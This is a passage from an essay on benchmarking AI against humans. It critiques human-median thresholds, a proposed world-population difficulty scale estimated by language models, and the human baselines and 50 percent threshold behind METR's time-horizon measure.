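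The thresholds need more care than the measurements. According to the team, a machine that scores below the human median on even one of the ten abilities "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". How many people would pass that test? If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. The share is then

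1 / (10 + 1) = about 9 percent

Ten people in eleven would have significant cognitive weaknesses under the rule applied to machines. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but with any correlation short of perfect, more than half of all people would fall below the median on at least one ability. Anyone who used this threshold to deny that a machine is at human level would be holding it to a standard that most humans fail. An easy safeguard is to report how many people in the human sample pass the threshold set for the machine.

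The team also does not name the country or countries that the sample should represent, even though upper secondary education is much more common in some than in others. Such a sample would not help with claims about professional skill, since most of its members could only guess at the answers to a bar exam.

### Difficulty on a world scale

Romero and colleagues want a single reference group for every test, namely everyone in the world. They define the difficulty of a question by the share *p* of the world's people who would answer it correctly:

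L = −log_B(*p*)

Here L is the level of difficulty, and the base B determines how much harder each level is than the one below. With B = 10, everybody can answer a level 0 question, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question.

Suppose that 80 percent of a sample of students solve a question that only 20 percent of the world's people could solve. Its level depends on which group we use:

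- for the students, −log₁₀(0.8) = 0.10
- for the world, −log₁₀(0.2) = 0.70

A machine that gets this question wrong has missed something the students found easy, but four in five people worldwide would miss it too. A correct answer looks trivial next to the students' results but fairly good next to the world's. Many disagreements about "human level" come down to a similar choice of whom to compare the machine with, and a common scale would at least force people to state that choice.

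The scale is also meant to make different abilities comparable. Romero and colleagues start from an existing rubric that a language model uses to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. In that rubric, one more level was always supposed to make success ten times rarer. They estimate that one more level makes success about 32 times rarer for task length, but only about 1.3 times rarer for spatial reasoning. A machine that reaches level 4 on both therefore outperforms far more people on the first than on the second.

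All this depends on knowing *p*, but nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead ask language models to estimate *p*, and there is no measurement to check the estimates against. One of their examples is a question from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The question gives a formula that relates the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute, and asks how fast he walks. Nineteen percent of the pupils solved it, which puts it at level 0.72 for them. Romero and colleagues then ask a model what percentage of people worldwide would solve it in 2025, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age and health.

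Romero and colleagues could check only a smaller step. They told a model how one group had done, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the success rate of the whole sample. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.53 and 0.71.

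These results look weaker when compared with the simpler method of leaving the group's own success rate unchanged. On TIMSS, a country's success rates correlated with those of the whole sample at 0.83 on average, and differed from them by about 13 points. The two sets of figures are averaged differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the models' adjustments helped.

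The estimates also worked much better for some countries than for others. The correlation between estimated and actual question difficulty was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, but only 0.02 in a group that included Egypt, Morocco, Indonesia, Singapore, Korea and Finland. Romero and colleagues attribute this gap to cultural distance from the models' training data and to differences in what schools teach. The gap is a serious problem for a world scale, because most people do not live in countries like those in the first group.

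Estimates for the world also varied widely between models. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. If two models underestimated a 60 percent success rate by 9 and 44 points, the first would put the question at level 0.29 and the second at 0.80. This gap is nearly as large as the one between students and the world in the earlier example, and it comes only from the choice of model.

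Romero and colleagues compare their reference population to the metre, whose exact length matters less than everyone using the same one. This is a good defence of using the scale to compare machines with one another, but it does not support the claim that a machine is above human level, which depends on an accurate estimate of what people can do.

They also point out that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so a machine might pass its average more easily than the average for healthy, educated adults. They answer that the world's population only sets the scale's units, and that one can still place any narrower group on the scale and compare the machine with that group.

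### Whose working hours?

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, expresses difficulty as the time people need for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

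where *t* is the time that people take and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The model itself usually works several times faster than people, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that it works for two hours.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models had reached about a working week by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

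METR's human task times come from professionals it hired in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They started each task with little background knowledge, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new employee or a freelancer.

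This lack of background can slow people down a great deal. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those rates, a maintainer could do a contractor's 40-hour week of work in about two to eight hours. The difference is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which are self-contained and require less prior knowledge.

AI models did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The contractors are the better baseline for measuring skill, since they and the models were both new to the code. A company that wants to know whether a model could do its maintainers' work needs the maintainers' times.

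METR's human times also leave out failures. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of the successful ones. If someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes such a person longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In a note for METR on the method's limitations (2026), one of the original paper's main authors replies that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but concedes that top engineers would have been faster, which would lower the horizons.

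The fixed 50 percent threshold raises a similar problem. If people complete only a third of the tasks of a certain length, a model that also completes a third has matched them, but those tasks are still beyond its horizon because its success rate is below 50 percent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares models' success rates with those of the people who attempted the tasks. The horizon has risen much more steeply on this measure than on METR's. This is the fairer scoring rule for a claim about matching people, provided that the people who failed did so because the tasks were hard and not because they lost interest.

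ErnestScribbler calculates that if the choice of people introduced an error as large as the ordinary spread between individuals, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so claims about the speed of progress are much safer than claims that a model matches a week of somebody's work.

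The same proportional increase in human time can also represent different increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but barely does so between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision.

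Good human data become scarcer as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. METR's latest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extend the range of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones.

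Others test judgment, where working time is a less obvious measure. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none useful. A fair comparison would need people to design evaluations too, and staff to judge both sets without knowing who had made which.

Timing skilled people for days is expensive, and *BRIDGE* (2026) explores whether researchers could predict human working times from how well AI models do on a task. Like Romero and colleagues' estimates, this would use models to fill in missing human data. It could work for tasks that are hard for people and models for the same reasons. But if a task is easy for people and hard for models, a time predicted from the models' failures may be much too long, and the comparison would hide the difference it was meant to measure. Researchers who use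 such predictions should still time some people on each new kind of task to see where the predictions go wrong.
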